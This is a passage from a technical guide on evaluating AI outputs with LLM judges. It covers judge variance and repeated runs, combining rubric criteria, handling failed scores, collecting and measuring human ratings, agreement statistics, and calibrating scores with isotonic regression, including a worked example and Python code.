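Much of this variation cancels out in an average over many outputs. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran the judge of the Arena-Hard chatbot benchmark without changing anything. The overall score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of the prompts. A team that reports only a system's average can tolerate far more run-to-run variation than one that acts on individual scores.

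### What repetition can and cannot remove

Averaging k independent runs divides the standard deviation of the random error by the square root of k. With the first set of probabilities above, the standard deviation is 0.94 for a single randomly drawn score, 0.42 for the average of 5 runs, and 0.21 for the average of 20 runs.

This applies only to errors that change from run to run, not to constant ones such as scoring a point too low or favouring long answers. In the physics study, the judge's essay rankings from different runs correlated at about 0.85 with each other but only about 0.1 with the human ranking. More runs would have made the judge's ranking more stable but hardly any closer to the human one.

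*LLM Judges as Raters* measured the sources of variance in scores when 12 judges scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times each. Differences in overall severity between judges accounted for 16.7% of the variance, judges' biases for or against particular essays for 14.3%, and variation between runs for 7.8%. Most of the rest came from real differences between the essays. Averaging three runs would remove about 13% of the variance that didn't come from differences between essays or their topics, and even unlimited runs would remove no more than about 19%. Calibration can correct a judge's overall severity, but neither calibration nor averaging runs removes its bias for or against particular essays.

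### How many runs are worth paying for

Frohn used 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to maths questions to test whether repeated judging improves accuracy. Several models judged each conversation against yes/no criteria, and the final verdict was the majority of one, three, five or seven runs. The extra runs did not significantly improve accuracy, because each model's verdicts already varied little between runs.

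The money for repeated runs would have been better spent on reasoning. Frohn estimates that 1,000 calls to GPT-5.4 cost $3.22 without reasoning and $3.95 with a low level of reasoning. Three runs without reasoning would therefore cost $9.66, and they raised kappa from 0.701 to 0.714. One run with low reasoning reached 0.760.

Less stable judgements need more runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, where the judge had to choose between two responses, a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the verdict from 50 runs. For rubric scores, the essay study suggests one or two runs are usually enough. Nine of its 12 judges reached a standard threshold for consistency with one run, and the other three needed two.

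When scores for some outputs vary much more than others, giving every output the same number of judge calls is wasteful. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) describes how to divide a fixed number of calls to minimize the largest error in any output's average score. If the variances were known, each output would get calls in proportion to its variance. An output whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 would get 16 times as many calls as one with 0.2. In practice the variances are unknown, so the method starts by scoring every output equally often. It then gives each new call to the output with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls already made, using a deliberately high estimate of the variance to avoid abandoning an output too early.

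Saha and colleagues tested this on 1,000 responses from HelpSteer2, a public dataset with human ratings. Two small judges, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 nano, scored each response 30 times on each of four qualities. The simulation drew from these stored scores. For GPT-4.1 nano's helpfulness scores, the largest error after 50,000 calls was 0.413 with equal allocation and 0.265 with the new method. Equal allocation still had an error of 0.291 after 100,000 calls.

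Saha and colleagues conclude that the method roughly halves the number of calls needed. That is somewhat generous, because the method matched equal allocation at half the budget in only four of the eight combinations of judge and quality, though it came fairly close in the others. The budgets were also very large. Even the initial phase took about 20 calls per response, more than most teams would make, and its length depended on a setting that the researchers had tuned on the same experiments. They measured error as the distance from the judge's own long-run average, so a judge that was consistently too severe could still have zero error.

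Repeated runs of a reasoning judge also have to be combined into one verdict. *Distribution-Calibrated Inference time compute for Thinking LLM-as-a-Judge* (Dadkhahi, Trabelsi and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for doing this when each run votes for response A, response B or a tie. The method calculates two numbers from the votes. The first is half the natural logarithm of (A votes + 1)/(B votes + 1), which is 0.09 for a 5-to-4 vote and 1.15 for a 9-to-0 vote, whereas a majority vote treats the two results the same. The second rises with the share of ties. A model with three parameters, fitted to a small set of human judgements, converts these two numbers into probabilities for A, B and a tie. The method then picks the verdict with the smallest expected error.

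With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, going from 4 to 12 runs reduced this method's average error on factual questions from 0.487 to 0.451, while the error of a majority vote rose from 0.615 to 0.647. On most tasks, the gains levelled off at about 12 runs. Dadkhahi and colleagues did not test 1-to-5 scores, but the same reasoning supports averaging the scores over taking the most common one. The most common score is 4 for both 4, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 4, 4, 4, 1, 1, but their averages are 4.4 and 2.8.

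The best number of runs also depends on the purpose. Suppose a team can make B calls and only wants a system's average score. If it makes k runs on each of B/k outputs, the variance of the average is (k × V + W)/B, where V is the variance between outputs and W is the variance between runs. This is smallest when k is 1, so if more outputs are available, scoring them is better than rescoring old ones. Repeats are more useful when individual scores matter. The team should use the same number of runs later as it did for the calibration set, because an average of five runs varies less than a single score.

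### Combining several criteria

A rubric with separate criteria gives several scores per output, which are usually combined into a weighted mean. Equal weights are also a choice, because they treat a point of clarity as worth as much as a point of safety. The invented example below shows two pieces of medical advice scored on four criteria.

| | Output A | Output B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 4 | 5 |
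| Completeness | 4 | 5 |
| Clarity | 4 | 5 |
| Safety | 4 | 1 |
| Mean with equal weights | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Mean with safety counted three times | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| Equal weights, with a minimum rule for safety | 4.0 | 1.0 |

With equal weights, the two outputs get the same score, although B could hurt someone. Counting safety three times separates them, but B still gets 3.0. Getting B below 2 would take more than three-quarters of the total weight on safety, which would leave the other criteria with little influence. The minimum rule in the last row solves this by capping the combined score at the safety score when safety is 1 or 2.

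Under a minimum rule, one mistaken safety score can give a good output a low combined score. The result also depends on whether the analyst applies the rule before or after averaging repeated runs. Suppose an output gets 5 for everything except safety, where three runs give 2, 3 and 3. Applying the rule to each run gives combined scores of 2, 4.5 and 4.5, which average 3.67. Averaging the safety scores first gives 2.67, which doesn't trigger the rule, so the combined score is 4.42. Applying the rule to each run is more cautious, and probably better if missing a dangerous answer is worse than flagging a safe one.

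A criterion's stated weight may also differ from its real influence on the combined score. If a judge gives nearly every output a 5 for clarity, that criterion raises all the combined scores but barely separates them, whatever its weight. The halo effect gives one general impression too much influence, because several criteria reflect it. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, scoring each criterion in its own call cut a measure of this overlap from 0.31 to 0.16. A combined score doesn't show how an output did on each criterion, so a team should store the separate scores. It will also need them if it decides to calibrate each criterion instead of the total.

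### How finely the raw score divides the outputs

These choices determine how many distinct raw scores a calibration map can adjust. A single whole-number score has 5 possible values, so the map is a list of five calibrated scores, and every output with a raw 4 gets the same one. The mean of four equally weighted whole-number criteria has 17 possible values, from 1 to 5 in steps of 0.25. The mean of five runs has 21 possible values, and a probability-weighted score is nearly continuous.

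Finer scores are useful only if the extra detail reflects real differences in quality. Wang and colleagues found some evidence that it does. GPT-4o's most likely scores tied in 17% of pairs. In about 72% of those ties, the response people preferred had the higher weighted score, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

The benefit may be small after calibration, though. Subasic and colleagues tested one calibration method on single scores and on the judge's whole distribution of scores. The median error against human ratings was 0.53 points in both cases, although using the distribution reproduced the spread of human ratings slightly better. Finer scores also leave fewer human ratings for each value, so the calibration map has to draw on ratings at neighbouring values to avoid fitting noise.

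### Failed, refused and missing scores

Some replies yield no usable score. The judge may break the required format, run out of tokens while reasoning, or refuse to score disturbing output. This is usually rare with capable models. Subasic and colleagues dropped at most 2% of the calls in their main dataset, but one very small judge, Qwen3.5-2B, had processing errors in up to 20% of cases.

Dropping outputs that the judge didn't score can bias the average, by an amount that depends on the scores they deserved. Suppose a judge scores 90 of 100 outputs, with an average of 4.2, and refuses the other 10 because they contain dangerous advice. If those 10 deserved a 2, the true average is 3.98, and dropping them makes the system look better than it is. An analyst who doesn't know what they deserved can still calculate limits for the true average. Giving all ten a 1 produces an average of 3.88,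 and giving them all a 5 produces 4.28. On a 1-to-5 scale, the distance between the limits is four times the share of missing scores, so it is 0.08 points if 2% are missing and 0.8 points if 20% are.

The damage can be worse when only one criterion is missing. If the judge refuses to score Output B in the table above on safety and the program averages the other three scores, the most dangerous output gets a perfect 5. The combined score should count as missing if any criterion with a minimum rule is missing.

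A retry is less likely to help with a refusal than with a formatting error. Replacing a missing score with a default such as 3 is risky because nobody can later tell it from a real 3. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) audits a judge's reliability by checking failed parses and the program's fallback behaviour as well as accuracy and bias. Scores outside the permitted range also need a rule. *LLM Judges as Raters* used a preset rule to move them to the nearest permitted value and kept the originals.

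If a chatbot declines to answer a question, the rubric should define how to score that refusal, as with any other response. When the judge itself refuses or otherwise can't score an output after a retry, the safest course is to send that output to a human rater and report the number of such outputs for each system, because two systems with different failure rates are not being compared on the same outputs.

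## Collecting human ratings and measuring the judge against them

Once an analyst has decided how to turn each reply into a raw score, people need to rate some of the same outputs so the analyst can check the judge and fit a calibration map.

### Choosing which outputs to rate

The outputs that people rate should be a random sample of those the results will describe. A team measuring how well a chatbot answers customers should sample real conversations, not test prompts or just the conversations that led to complaints. The sample size needed depends mostly on how flexible the calibration map is.

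A simple random sample may contain very few bad outputs. Suppose a judge has scored 10,000 outputs and given 500 of them a 1 or a 2. A random sample of 200 would include only about ten of those, which is too few to learn how people rate low-scoring outputs. The team can instead draw 100 from the 500 low-scoring outputs and 100 from the other 9,500, as long as it records the sampling rates. Each low-scoring output in the sample stands for 5 outputs in the population, and each of the others stands for 95. If people give the first group an average of 2.4 and the second an average of 3.8, the plain average of the sample is 3.1. The weighted average, which is the right estimate of the population average, is (500 × 2.4 + 9,500 × 3.8)/10,000 = 3.73.

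Agreement figures need the same weights, because they depend on how much the sampled outputs vary in quality. A judge can easily separate terrible outputs from excellent ones, so a sample with many of both produces a higher correlation than ordinary outputs would, and a sample with a narrow range of quality produces a lower one. *M-GATE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that uses 1-to-5 ratings, balanced its sample across bands of scores to cover the whole scale. It warns that agreement within a single band is weak evidence of a judge's quality, because the scores there hardly vary. *SCICONVBENCH* (2026), a benchmark of how well models clarify vague scientific tasks, checked its judges on 80 cases balanced across two kinds of task, four domains and four outcomes. Balancing ensures that the check covers every kind of case, but the overall figures describe ordinary use only after weighting.

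A calibration map estimates the average human rating at each judge score. Sampling outputs by the judge's score doesn't distort that average, but selecting them by their human ratings does. For example, a team that discards the outputs its raters gave a 3, because they seem uninformative, will fit the wrong map.

### Collecting the ratings

Raters should use the same rubric and source material as the judge. *MedConsultBench* (2026), a benchmark for medical consultation systems, describes a suitable procedure in which two board-certified clinicians independently rate each case with the judge's rubric. Raters can later discuss their differences and agree on a final score, but the team should keep the original ratings because only those show how consistently people apply the rubric.

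The raters should not see the judge's score. Someone who sees a 2 will probably give a rating closer to 2, which makes the measured agreement too high. It is also sensible to hide the name of the system that produced each output, since the name could influence the rating. In their study of grading scales, Li and colleagues shuffled the items within each session to limit fatigue and the influence of one item on the next. Each rater should get a mix of outputs from all the systems, because otherwise one severe rater could make a single system look bad.

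At least part of the sample needs ratings from two or more people. Lyu and Thompson used workplace data with only one rating per response, so they could not tell whether a given disagreement came from the worker, the judge or both. But rating every output several times is usually a poor use of money because, as with judge calls, the same number of ratings gives a more precise average when it covers more outputs. A reasonable plan is to collect one rating for most of the sample and two or three for a randomly chosen part.

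### Splitting the outputs by task

The team then splits the rated outputs into a calibration set, for fitting the map, and a held-out set, for testing it. All outputs for the same task, such as five systems' summaries of one article, should go in the same set. If they were split, the map could fit something peculiar to that article, such as a topic the judge scores unusually harshly, and the held-out set would share the peculiarity. The test would then overstate how well the map works on new articles.

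Lyu and Thompson's data has 36,649 ratings for training, 4,646 for validation and 4,501 for testing, with no task or worker in more than one set. The same occupations and response-writing models appear in all three sets, so the test covers new tasks and workers but not new occupations or models.

Outputs from the same task also provide less information than the same number of outputs from different tasks. If 200 outputs come from 40 tasks, five from each, and ratings within a task correlate at 0.3, the variance of the average rating is 1 + (5 − 1) × 0.3 = 2.2 times what it would be for unrelated outputs. The 200 outputs therefore provide about as much information as 91 unrelated ones.

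A bootstrap can take this into account. It draws many new samples from the data with replacement, recalculates the statistic for each, and uses the spread of the results to measure uncertainty. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation*, recommend drawing whole clusters of related decisions, because drawing single decisions usually makes the confidence interval too narrow. Lyu and Thompson resampled whole tasks 1,000 times.

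### How reliable the raters are

Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between outputs. One common measure is the intraclass correlation. It splits the variance of the ratings into three parts: differences between outputs, differences in severity between raters, and everything else. For a single rating,

intraclass correlation = V(outputs) / (V(outputs) + V(raters) + V(rest))

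For the average of k raters, the last two terms are divided by k, because individual quirks partly cancel out.

For example, rater A gives five outputs 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and rater B gives each of them one point less. The variance between outputs is 1.3, the variance between raters is 0.5, and the residual variance is 0. The intraclass correlation is 1.3/1.8 = 0.72 for a single rating and 1.3/1.55 = 0.84 for the average of the two. The ordinary correlation between A and B, however, is 1.

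For two raters on a 1-to-5 scale, many researchers use quadratic weighted kappa instead:

weighted kappa = 1 − (average squared difference) / (average squared difference expected by chance)

The chance figure comes from pairing A's ratings with B's at random. A two-point difference counts four times as much as a one-point difference. In the example, the actual figure is 1 and the chance figure is 3.08, so kappa is 0.68. When different people rate different outputs, Krippendorff's alpha is more convenient because it can handle missing ratings.

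Li and colleagues found large differences in reliability between six benchmarks that were not visible in the pooled figures, so a team with several kinds of task should calculate reliability separately for each kind.

### How unreliable ratings lower the correlation

Even a perfect judge can't predict the random part of a person's rating. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect on correlations in 1904:

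observed correlation = true correlation × √(human reliability × judge reliability)

If the true correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings is 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.9 and 0.6 respectively, the observed correlation will be about 0.8 × √(0.9 × 0.6) = 0.59. With the same reliabilities, even a true correlation of 1 would give an observed correlation of only about 0.73.

Averaging several people's ratings makes the human scores more reliable. If one rating has reliability r, the average of k ratings has reliability kr/(1 + (k − 1)r). Averaging three ratings would raise a reliability of 0.6 to 0.82, and the judge's observed correlation with the human scores would rise from 0.59 to 0.69 with no change in the judge. Correlations from two studies are therefore hard to compare if one used single ratings and the other used averages.

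An analyst can reverse the formula and divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. The result estimates how well the judge would agree with the average of a very large panel of similar raters. Its accuracy depends on the reliability estimates, and the formula assumes that the judge's errors are unrelated to the raters'. If confident writing sways both the raters and the judge, their shared error raises the correlation. A judge's consistency across repeated runs also overstates its reliability, because a constant bias affects every run equally. The corrected correlation should appear next to the observed one.

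Rater noise affects other measures differently. Lyu and Thompson point out that random errors that average zero don't create a mean bias. A judge that scores well below people on average is therefore probably severe, however noisy the ratings. Noise does increase squared error. If single human ratings have a variance of 1.0 and a reliability of 0.6, the noise has a variance of 0.4, and no judge's expected mean squared error against new single ratings can be below 0.4.

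### Disagreement that isn't error

Spearman's formula treats every difference between raters as noise, but some differences are legitimate. One clinician may find a long list of warnings thorough, while another thinks it buries the advice. Averaging hides this disagreement, because a mediocre output rated 3, 3 and 3 has the same mean as a controversial one rated 1, 3 and 5.

Disagreement among human raters can also make a judge look better than it is. In *Beyond correlation*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024) grouped SummEval's summaries by how well the three experts agreed on them. For coherence, on the most disputed summaries, Mistral Large 2 had an alpha of 0.55 with the experts' median rating, while the experts' alpha with each other was only 0.19, so the judge seemed better than the experts. But on the summaries where all three experts gave the same rating, the judge's alpha was 0.35,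 and the experts' was 1 by definition.

Elangovan and colleagues reproduced the effect in a simulation using random labels. When the simulated people mostly disagreed, these labels seemed to match human opinion better than the people matched each other. If two people disagree, a third label can match one of them or neither, so it can't agree with them less than they agree with each other.

A fair comparison tests a human rater in the same way as the judge. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) does this by comparing each rater with the median of the others. One of its datasets contains 400 commit messages, the short notes programmers write to describe changes to their code. Six people rated how well each message explained the reason for the change, on a scale from 0 to 4, and the judge was GPT-4. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha.

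| Messages | Judge and the human median | Humans and each other | One human and the median of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six ratings equal (85) | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ratings up to one point apart (115) | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ratings two or more points apart (200) | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

Comparing the judge's overall score of 0.75 with people's 0.69 favours the judge. The judge was compared with the median human rating, which smooths out individual quirks, while people were compared with one another. One person scored 0.78 against the median of the others. On the most disputed messages, the judge scored 0.63 and people scored 0.57, but the difference was not statistically significant.

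Even this baseline can mislead when the analyst looks only at disputed outputs. Those outputs were selected because the raters disagreed, so the raters' agreement has to be low, whereas the judge's scores played no part in the selection. He et al. tested this on another dataset by putting a person in the judge's place. On disputed summaries of computer code, that person's agreement was higher than the remaining raters' by 0.48 for one programming language and 0.39 for another. GPT-4-turbo's agreement, measured the same way, was higher by 0.26 and 0.30.

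Newer judges did not do consistently better. Over all 400 commit messages, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had alphas between 0.60 and 0.64 on the same criterion, below both the human baseline and GPT-4. They used a prompt that earlier researchers had chosen because it worked well with GPT-4. Alpha also falls when a judge is consistently too severe or too lenient, so calibration might remove part of the gap.

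*Judge's Verdict* (2025) classed a judge as human-like if its kappa was within one standard deviation of the human average, which was 0.801. The judges that met this criterion had kappas between 0.781 and 0.816.

### When one person would accept two scores

A single rater may also find both a 3 and a 4 reasonable but have to choose one. Suppose half of the raters call a comment toxic. Perhaps half are sure it is toxic and the rest are sure it isn't, or perhaps everyone finds both answers reasonable and picks one at random. The ratings look the same in both cases. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) proved in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that forced choices can't reveal the difference unless the instructions say what to do when several answers seem right, for example by offering a "maybe".

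This affects the choice of judge because people and models may pick different answers when more than one seems reasonable. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine models on 11 rating tasks. Judges selected for their agreement with ratings in which people had to pick one answer performed up to 31% worse than judges selected using ratings in which people could mark every answer they found reasonable. In one toxicity task, Mistral Small ranked best when people could mark several answers and second worst when they had to pick one.

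When two scores on a 1-to-5 rubric seem equally right, the easiest remedy is probably a rule for both the raters and the judge, such as "give the lower score". For a small part of the sample, a team could also ask raters to mark every score they would accept, then count how often the judge's score is among them.

The team can reasonably calibrate the judge's scores to the average rating that a particular group of people would give. But it should also keep the individual ratings and report how often people disagreed, because a calibrated 3 may mean either that most people found the text mediocre or that some rated it high and others low.

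### Comparing 100 scores with 100 ratings

The following invented table shows 100 outputs drawn at random. Each has a judge score and one human rating.

| Judge's score | Human 1 | Human 2 | Human 3 | Human 4 | Human 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 | 9 | 0 | 30 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 9 | 18 | 6 | 35 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
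| Total | 5 | 13 | 32 | 39 | 11 | 100 |

The judge's mean score is 3.25 and the human mean is 3.38. The two scores match for the 39 outputs on the diagonal, differ by one point for 46 outputs, by two points for 14 and by three points for one. The mean absolute error is (46 × 1 + 14 × 2 + 1 × 3)/100 = 0.77, and the mean squared error is (46 × 1 + 14 × 4 + 1 × 9)/100 = 1.11.

It helps to compare the judge with two constant baselines. One gives every output a 4, the most common human rating, and the other gives every output 3.38, the mean human rating.

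| Measure | Judge | Always 4 | Always 3.38 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean bias | −0.13 | +0.62 | 0 |
| Exact agreement | 39% | 39% | 0% |
| Within one point | 85% | 82% | 71% |
| Mean absolute error | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Mean squared error | 1.11 | 1.40 | 1.02 |
| Correlation | 0.48 | undefined | undefined |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

Exact agreement is easy to understand, but the judge's 39% is about the same as a program would get by always answering 4. The judge's 85% agreement within one point is hardly more informative, because most human ratings are 3s and 4s. Ordinary kappa corrects for chance. Given how often each score occurs, 27% of the scores would match by luck, so kappa is (0.39 − 0.27)/(1 − 0.27) = 0.16. This measure is harsh for a 1-to-5 scale because it treats a one-point error the same as a four-point error.

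On average, the judge scores slightly lower than the human raters, with a mean bias of −0.13. Mean bias doesn't measure the accuracy of individual scores. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so even the program that always answers 3.38 has a mean bias of zero.

Correlation shows that the judge's scores contain some information about quality, unlike either constant, but it ignores differences in level and spread. Weighted kappa penalizes both, and equals the correlation only if the two sets of scores have the same mean and variance. For the paralegal's five summaries, where the correlation was 1, weighted kappa is only 0.20. In the 100-output example both are 0.48, so a difference in overall level or spread is not the main problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, used a similar comparison for three judges. The judges agreed on scores about as much as on rankings,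 which suggested that they differed in more than severity.

The judge's squared error in the table is 1.11, which is higher than the 1.02 from guessing the human mean every time. That 1.02 is the variance of the human ratings. With 100 outputs, a gap this small could easily be chance, but it also has a general cause. If a judge has the same mean and variance as people and its correlation with them is r, its mean squared error is 2(1 − r) times the human variance. This is higher than the error from guessing the mean whenever r is below 0.5. The judge spreads its scores as widely as people do, although it can predict only part of the variation in their ratings, and this produces some large errors. Squaring gives those errors extra weight. Absolute error doesn't, and on that measure the judge still beats both constants.

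All these figures are uncertain. With 100 unrelated outputs, the usual 95% interval for a correlation of 0.48 is 0.31 to 0.62, and the interval for exact agreement is about 29% to 49%.

### Choosing what to report

Rao and Callison-Burch surveyed 24 papers on AI judges and found that researchers rarely explained how they had handled ties, refusals and invalid outputs. They recommend naming the scale before the measure. For 1-to-5 scores, they suggest weighted kappa or another measure that accounts for the order of the scores. Their mathematical results concern yes/no verdicts, for which the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations are equal. If a 4 or 5 counts as a pass in the table of 100 outputs, all three are 0.42, and reporting them together would wrongly suggest three separate pieces of evidence.

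Rank correlations are less redundant on a 1-to-5 scale, but ties can affect them. With 100 outputs and five possible scores, at least 20 outputs must share a score. For summaries whose relevance experts agreed on, Elangovan and colleagues found that one judge's Spearman correlation was 0.49 using the median of its 20 runs and 0.60 using the mean, which breaks many ties. Leaving ties out of the accuracy calculation can also hide how rarely a judge gives two responses different scores. In Lyu and Thompson's audit, Llama 3.3 70B gave different scores in only 5.1% of the pairs where workers preferred one response. It was right in 63.1% of those, but counting ties as half right reduced its accuracy to 50.7%.

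Raw agreement should be reported with a chance-corrected measure such as kappa. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench and found that exact agreement was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, had an exact agreement of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. However, kappa can fall close to zero when nearly all outputs deserve the same score, even if the judge and human raters rarely disagree. Gwet's AC2 is an alternative that is less sensitive to this problem.

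The full table of judge scores against human ratings is more useful than any of these summaries, and it is small. It can show whether the judge is too strict or too lenient. Kappa and the correlations can't, because they would stay the same if the judge's scores and the human ratings were swapped. With a pass mark of 4, people pass 50 outputs and the judge passes 45, but they disagree about 29, with the judge failing 17 that people pass and passing 12 that people fail. The judge also gives a 1 or 2 to only 7 of the 18 outputs that people scored that low.

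In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) shows how much such a breakdown can change the choice of judge. Ren compared five judges' decisions with physicians' decisions about whether medical answers met certain criteria, using 6,853 labelled cases. A judge that always answered "met" would have agreed with the physicians' consensus 85.2% of the time.

| Judge | Agreement with consensus | Correct when physicians said "met" | Correct when physicians said "not met" |
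|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.7% | 96.3% | 44.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 81.6% | 84.0% | 67.9% |
| GPT-5 | 71.8% | 70.1% | 81.9% |
| Always "met" | 85.2% | 100% | 0% |

Llama 4 Maverick had the highest overall agreement but missed more than half of the failures. Ren chose gpt-oss-120b, which was more balanced and had the overall share of "met" verdicts closest to the physicians'.

Averages over several criteria can be just as misleading. Rao and Callison-Burch give the example of an easy, common criterion with a kappa of 0.9 and a hard, rare one with a kappa of 0.2. Pooling all the decisions gives about 0.85, and averaging the two kappas gives 0.55.

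The main measure of a judge should match how the team will use its scores. Lyu and Thompson repeatedly chose the best judge on half of the tasks, using different measures, and tested how accurately it estimated the share of acceptable responses in the other half. Judges chosen for ordering responses well were off by 10.5 percentage points on average, and judges chosen for estimating that share well were off by 5.8. Choosing the judge with the smallest mean bias worked worst, with an error of 17.3 points, because it always selected a judge whose average score was nearly right but whose scores bunched together near the pass mark.

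## Fitting an isotonic regression from judge scores to human ratings

In the table of 100 outputs, people gave an average rating of 3.80 to the 35 outputs that the judge had scored 4. A simple calibration map would replace each judge score with the average human rating of the outputs that received it, so every 4 would become 3.80. Isotonic regression does the same, except that it never gives a higher judge score a lower calibrated score.

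### The best fit that never decreases

Suppose n outputs have judge scores j₁ to jₙ and human ratings h₁ to hₙ. Isotonic regression finds the function f that minimizes

(h₁ − f(j₁))² + (h₂ − f(j₂))² + … + (hₙ − f(jₙ))²

among all functions that never decrease, meaning that f(a) ≤ f(b) whenever a < b. The shape is otherwise free, so the function can rise steeply between two scores and stay flat between two others. There are also no settings to tune, as van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out.

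Without the restriction, the best value for each judge score would be the mean rating of the outputs with that score, because the mean of a set of numbers minimizes the sum of squared differences from them. For judge scores 1 to 5 in the example, those means are 2.40, 3.10, 2.90, 3.80 and 4.40. The means for scores 2 and 3 are out of order, since people rated the outputs that the judge scored 2 higher on average than those it scored 3.

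The best non-decreasing function has to give those two scores the same value. Suppose it gave the 3s a higher value than the 2s. Then either the 2s' value would be below their average rating of 3.10, or the 3s' value would be above their average rating of 2.90. Moving that value slightly towards its average would reduce the error without breaking the order, so the function wouldn't have been the best one. The best shared value is the average of all 50 ratings, 2.98.

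### Pooling neighbours that are out of order

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm repeats this step until no scores are out of order:

1. Sort the outputs by judge score, and put all outputs with the same score in one block.
2. Calculate the average human rating in each block.
3. Find two neighbouring blocks where the lower-scoring block has the higher average. Merge them, and take the average of all the ratings in the merged block.
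4. Repeat step 3 until the averages never decrease.
5. Give each judge score the average of its block.

A merge can create a new violation with the block below. For example, if three blocks of equal size have averages of 3.0, 3.4 and 2.4, the last two merge to 2.9. This is lower than 3.0, so all three merge to 2.93.

The algorithm goes back to Ayer, Brunk and colleagues' 1955 paper, *An Empirical Distribution Function for Sampling with Incomplete Information*. They estimated a series of probabilities that they knew could never increase from one set of trials to the next. When two neighbouring success rates were out of order, they replaced both with the combined rate and checked again. They showed that this gives the maximum likelihood estimates, the probabilities that make the observed results most likely.

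The calibrated values also have an explicit formula, which *Adversarial Sign-Corrupted Isotonic Regression* (2022) credits to Barlow and colleagues' textbook, *Statistical inference under order restrictions* (1972). For each starting score a at or below the judge score k, the formula takes the smallest average rating over all ranges that run from a to a score at or above k. The calibrated value for k is the largest of these minimums. For k = 3 in the example, the minimums are 2.93 when starting from 1, 2.98 from 2 and 2.90 from 3, so the value is 2.98.

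The following Python function runs the algorithm on a list of judge scores, counts and average ratings.

```
def isotonic_map(levels):
    # levels: (judge score, number of ratings, average rating),
    # with the lowest judge score first
    blocks = []
    for score, n, avg in levels:
        blocks.append(([score], n, avg))
        while len(blocks) > 1 and blocks[-2][2] > blocks[-1][2]:
            high = blocks.pop()
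            low = blocks.pop()
            n = low[1] + high[1]
            avg = (low[1] * low[2] + high[1] * high[2]) / n
            blocks.append((low[0] + high[0], n, avg))
    return {s: avg for scores, n, avg in blocks for s in scores}

isotonic_map([(1, 5, 2.40), (2, 20, 3.10), (3, 30, 2.90),
              (4, 35, 3.80), (5, 10, 4.40)])
# {1: 2.40, 2: 2.98, 3: 2.98, 4: 3.80, 5: 4.40}
```

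Subasic and colleagues found that each of their calibration methods, including isotonic regression, took less than 10 milliseconds per fit on a laptop, so computing time is not a concern.

### The map for the 100 outputs

| Judge's score | Outputs | Average human rating | Calibrated score | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 20 | 3.10 | 2.98 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 30 | 2.90 | 2.98 | 0.13 |
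| 4 | 35 | 3.80 | 3.80 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 10 | 4.40 | 4.40 | 0.22 |

With whole-number judge scores, isotonic regression is a table of the average human rating for each score, adjusted where necessary so that the averages never decrease as the judge score rises. The map raises the judge's 1s by 1.40 points and lowers its 5s by 0.60, whereas adding a constant would shift every score by the same amount.

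The average calibrated score is (5 × 2.40 + 50 × 2.98 + 35 × 3.80 + 10 × 4.40)/100 = 3.38, the same as the human average. The two averages always match on the data used for the fit, because each block's calibrated score times its number of outputs equals the sum of its human ratings, and these sums add up to the total of all the ratings. A mean bias of zero on the calibration set is therefore no evidence that the map works. The two averages will usually differ on new outputs.

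On the same 100 outputs, calibration lowers the mean squared error from 1.11 to 0.72 and the mean absolute error from 0.77 to 0.65. Always answering 3.38 gives a mean squared error of 1.02, which is lower than the raw judge's but clearly higher than the calibrated judge's. Enforcing the order raises the mean squared error only slightly, from 0.717 with unrestricted averages to 0.722.

However, half of the outputs now share a score of 2.98, so the calibrated scores no longer distinguish the judge's 2s from its 3s. The distinction wasn't useful in this sample, but a larger sample might show that people rate the 3s slightly higher, so the raw scores are worth keeping.

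Losing distinctions between scores can worsen the ranking of outputs. In *Who Judges the Judge?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) fitted isotonic maps for ten judges on several datasets. When Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the completeness of summaries in one dataset, its rank correlation with human ratings (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after calibration, because the map had turned many 5s into 4s. Across all the summary datasets, the same judge's correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.51. The paper's example maps turn whole numbers into whole numbers, so rounding may have caused part of the loss. Calibrated scores don't need rounding. Rounding the example's map to 2, 3, 3, 4 and 4 would merge the judge's 4s with its 5s, although people rated the 5s 0.60 points higher.

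### Few ratings at the ends of the scale

The calibrated score for the judge's 1s depends on only five outputs, which people rated 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4. Their average of 2.40 has a standard error of 0.51 and a 95% interval from about 1.0 to 3.8, so we can hardly tell whether people consider outputs that the judge scores 1 terrible or fairly good. The interval for the judge's 4s runs from about 3.5 to 4.1.

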